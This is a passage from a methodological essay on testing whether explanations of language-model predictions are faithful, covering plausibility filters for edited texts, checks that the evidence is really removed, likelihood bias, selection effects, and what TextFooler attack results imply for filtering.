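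Mihaila and colleagues average this word overlap with the similarity of sentence embeddings. Their measure would reflect that "I disliked that film" means much the same as the original, but it penalises any change of meaning. A test of evidence has to change the meaning, so a high similarity score can indicate that the edit changed too little. To account for both similarity and plausibility, an investigator could multiply π(z) by a separate plausibility score.

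Mayne and colleagues' comparison of real records shows that closeness and plausibility are different. They measured closeness by Hamming distance, the number of features in which two records differ, and a distant record was no less plausible than a close one.

### Checking that the evidence is gone

Plausibility alone is not enough, because a paraphrase scores well without removing any evidence. "She has a temperature of 39.4 °C" would pass any filter for naturalness, and the model's unchanged answer would then look like proof that the temperature did not matter. A second check has to confirm that the edit changed the evidence as intended.

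One way is to give the altered note to a separate model and ask it about the fact. The prompts that Dhaini and colleagues used to test explanations are a convenient template, because they mention that words may be redacted and allow the answer "unknown" if the text does not contain enough information to answer the question. For the clinical note, the question could be "What is her temperature?"

| Second sentence | Correct answer | What the edit did |
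|---|---|---|
| She has a temperature of 39.4 °C. | 39.4 °C | Removed nothing |
| (deleted) | Unknown | Withheld the reading |
| Her temperature is [REDACTED]. | Unknown | Withheld the reading |
| Her temperature is 37.0 °C. | 37.0 °C | Replaced the reading |

Whether the evidence counts as gone depends on the question the checking model is asked. After deletion, the answer to "Does she have a fever?" is still yes, because of the sentence about Monday. An investigator who wants to test the influence of the fever should therefore ask about the fever. If the fact is public knowledge, the checking model may answer from memory, so the investigator should also ask it the question without the document. If it still answers correctly, its answers about the altered document cannot show whether the evidence is gone.

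*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) shows why the two checks should be separate. In an audit of automatically edited pictures, the intended object was missing in 93.3% of judgments, and the task still made sense in 86.1%. If these figures cover the same judgments, between 79% and 86% passed both checks, so reporting only the first figure would have overstated the share of usable edits.

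### What likelihood rewards

Common wording gets a higher likelihood, whether or not it is right for the text. When Salazar and colleagues used GPT-2 to choose among candidate transcriptions of speech, the model ranked "class in truth" above the less common "clasping truth", although the speaker had said "clapping truth". A filter based on likelihood would keep bland replacements and discard specific ones.

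With infilling, this bias restores the evidence. In the clinical note, infilling the reading lowered the score by 0.12. Discarding every reading to which the infiller gave a probability below 0.25 removes the only normal temperature and leaves 38.5 and 39.4 °C, one of which is the original reading. The average answer then rises to 0.74, and the drop halves to 0.06.

A low likelihood also does not show that a text disturbs the model. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) compared how well language models turned true, fictional and false data into sentences. False data lowered the average rating for faithfulness to the input by only 0.049 on a scale from 1 to 5. Restating data is easier than weighing it for a decision, so false content might have a larger effect on a medical recommendation. But discarding every text with surprising content would probably remove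 many usable ones.

### When the scorer and the tested model differ

Ideally, the model under test would score the texts itself, since which texts are unfamiliar depends on its training. But many online services do not return the probabilities of the words in a prompt, so investigators often have to use a different model. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's results show how much the choice of model could matter. They tested two versions of Gemma with the same architecture and size. At least 93% of the texts with mask tokens fell beyond one version's limit, while almost none fell beyond the other's.

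They interpret the second result as resilience, meaning that fine-tuning made the model less sensitive to corrupted text. But they also cite research that found fine-tuning erodes the general knowledge of language a model needs to detect such corruption. The fine-tuned model could then be a poor measure of naturalness and still respond oddly to a mask token.

Another experiment gives some support to Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's interpretation. They ranked explanation methods by how few words had to change before the answer flipped, and repeated this with each replacement. All the replacements led to similar rankings for the fine-tuned model, but for the general model only the rankings from the three infilling models were similar. Unnatural text may explain this disagreement, as they suggest. But the three infilling models were trained on the same kind of examples and given the same instruction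 to write text for a different label, so their rankings might have been similar even if all three were misleading.

Likelihood can also conflict with other measures of disturbance. Hase and colleagues used accuracy and found that the mask token was one of the two least disturbing replacements for BERT and RoBERTa, while infilling regularly did much worse than the best replacement. The general Gemma model's likelihoods favour infilling over the mask token. The rankings differ partly because BERT and RoBERTa were trained on texts with mask tokens, and because accuracy falls when infilling adds false evidence. Neither ranking therefore reliably predicts how another model will respond.

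### Which cases a filter removes

Discarding implausible texts also changes which cases a study describes. Suppose an investigator deletes the temperature from 100 notes. In 60 of them, another sentence mentions the fever, and the score drops by 0.10 on average. In the other 40, the temperature is the only sign of fever, and the score drops by 0.30 on average. The average drop over all 100 notes is 0.18.

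Deletion is more likely to leave a loose reference such as "the fever" in the first group. If the filter keeps only 10 of those 60 notes and all of the other 40, the average rises to 0.26. The increase comes entirely from which notes were kept, since no individual measurement has changed. An investigator can guard against this by fixing the threshold before seeing the model's answers and by reporting the results with and without the filter and the number of notes of each kind it removed. Control edits should go through the same filter.

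### Whether filtering reduces misleading flips

No published study appears to have measured whether filtering by plausibility reduces misleading flips in tests that remove evidence. The closest results come from Morris and colleagues' work on adversarial attacks, which search for small changes that make a model give a wrong answer. They examined TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with supposed synonyms until the answer changes. It succeeded against BERT classifiers on 85% to 95% of texts, depending on the dataset.

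They then added a grammar checker and required the new words and sentences to be much more similar to the originals. The success rate fell to between 5% and 15%. Removing the filters one at a time shows that this drop is weaker support for filtering than it first appears.

| Filters in use | Attack success over five datasets (%) |
|---|---|
| All three | 5.3–14.3 |
| All except the grammar checker | 5.8–15.4 |
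| All except sentence similarity | 22.9–45.0 |
| All except word similarity | 52.9–87.1 |

Removing the grammar checker raised the success rate by less than two percentage points on every dataset. The limits on similarity accounted for nearly all of the reduction in the success rate, partly because they blocked swaps between words that are not synonyms, such as "baffling" for "riveting". A prediction that flips after such a swap is not misleading, because the evidence changed. A test of evidence cannot use these limits, since they would also block the edits it needs to make.

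The experiment doesn't show that naturalness is unimportant. The strict limits on similarity still applied when the researchers removed the grammar checker, and may already have excluded most of the ungrammatical texts. A grammar checker is also cruder than a likelihood score, and swapping synonyms damages a text less than deleting words or inserting markers.

A direct test would need two sets of edits. In the first, investigators would alter only irrelevant text, so that every flip was misleading. In the second, they would remove evidence they had trained the model to depend on. Filtering by a useful plausibility score would discard a larger share of the flips in the first set than in the second. It would also have to work better than discarding the cases in which the model was nearly tied between answers before the edit.
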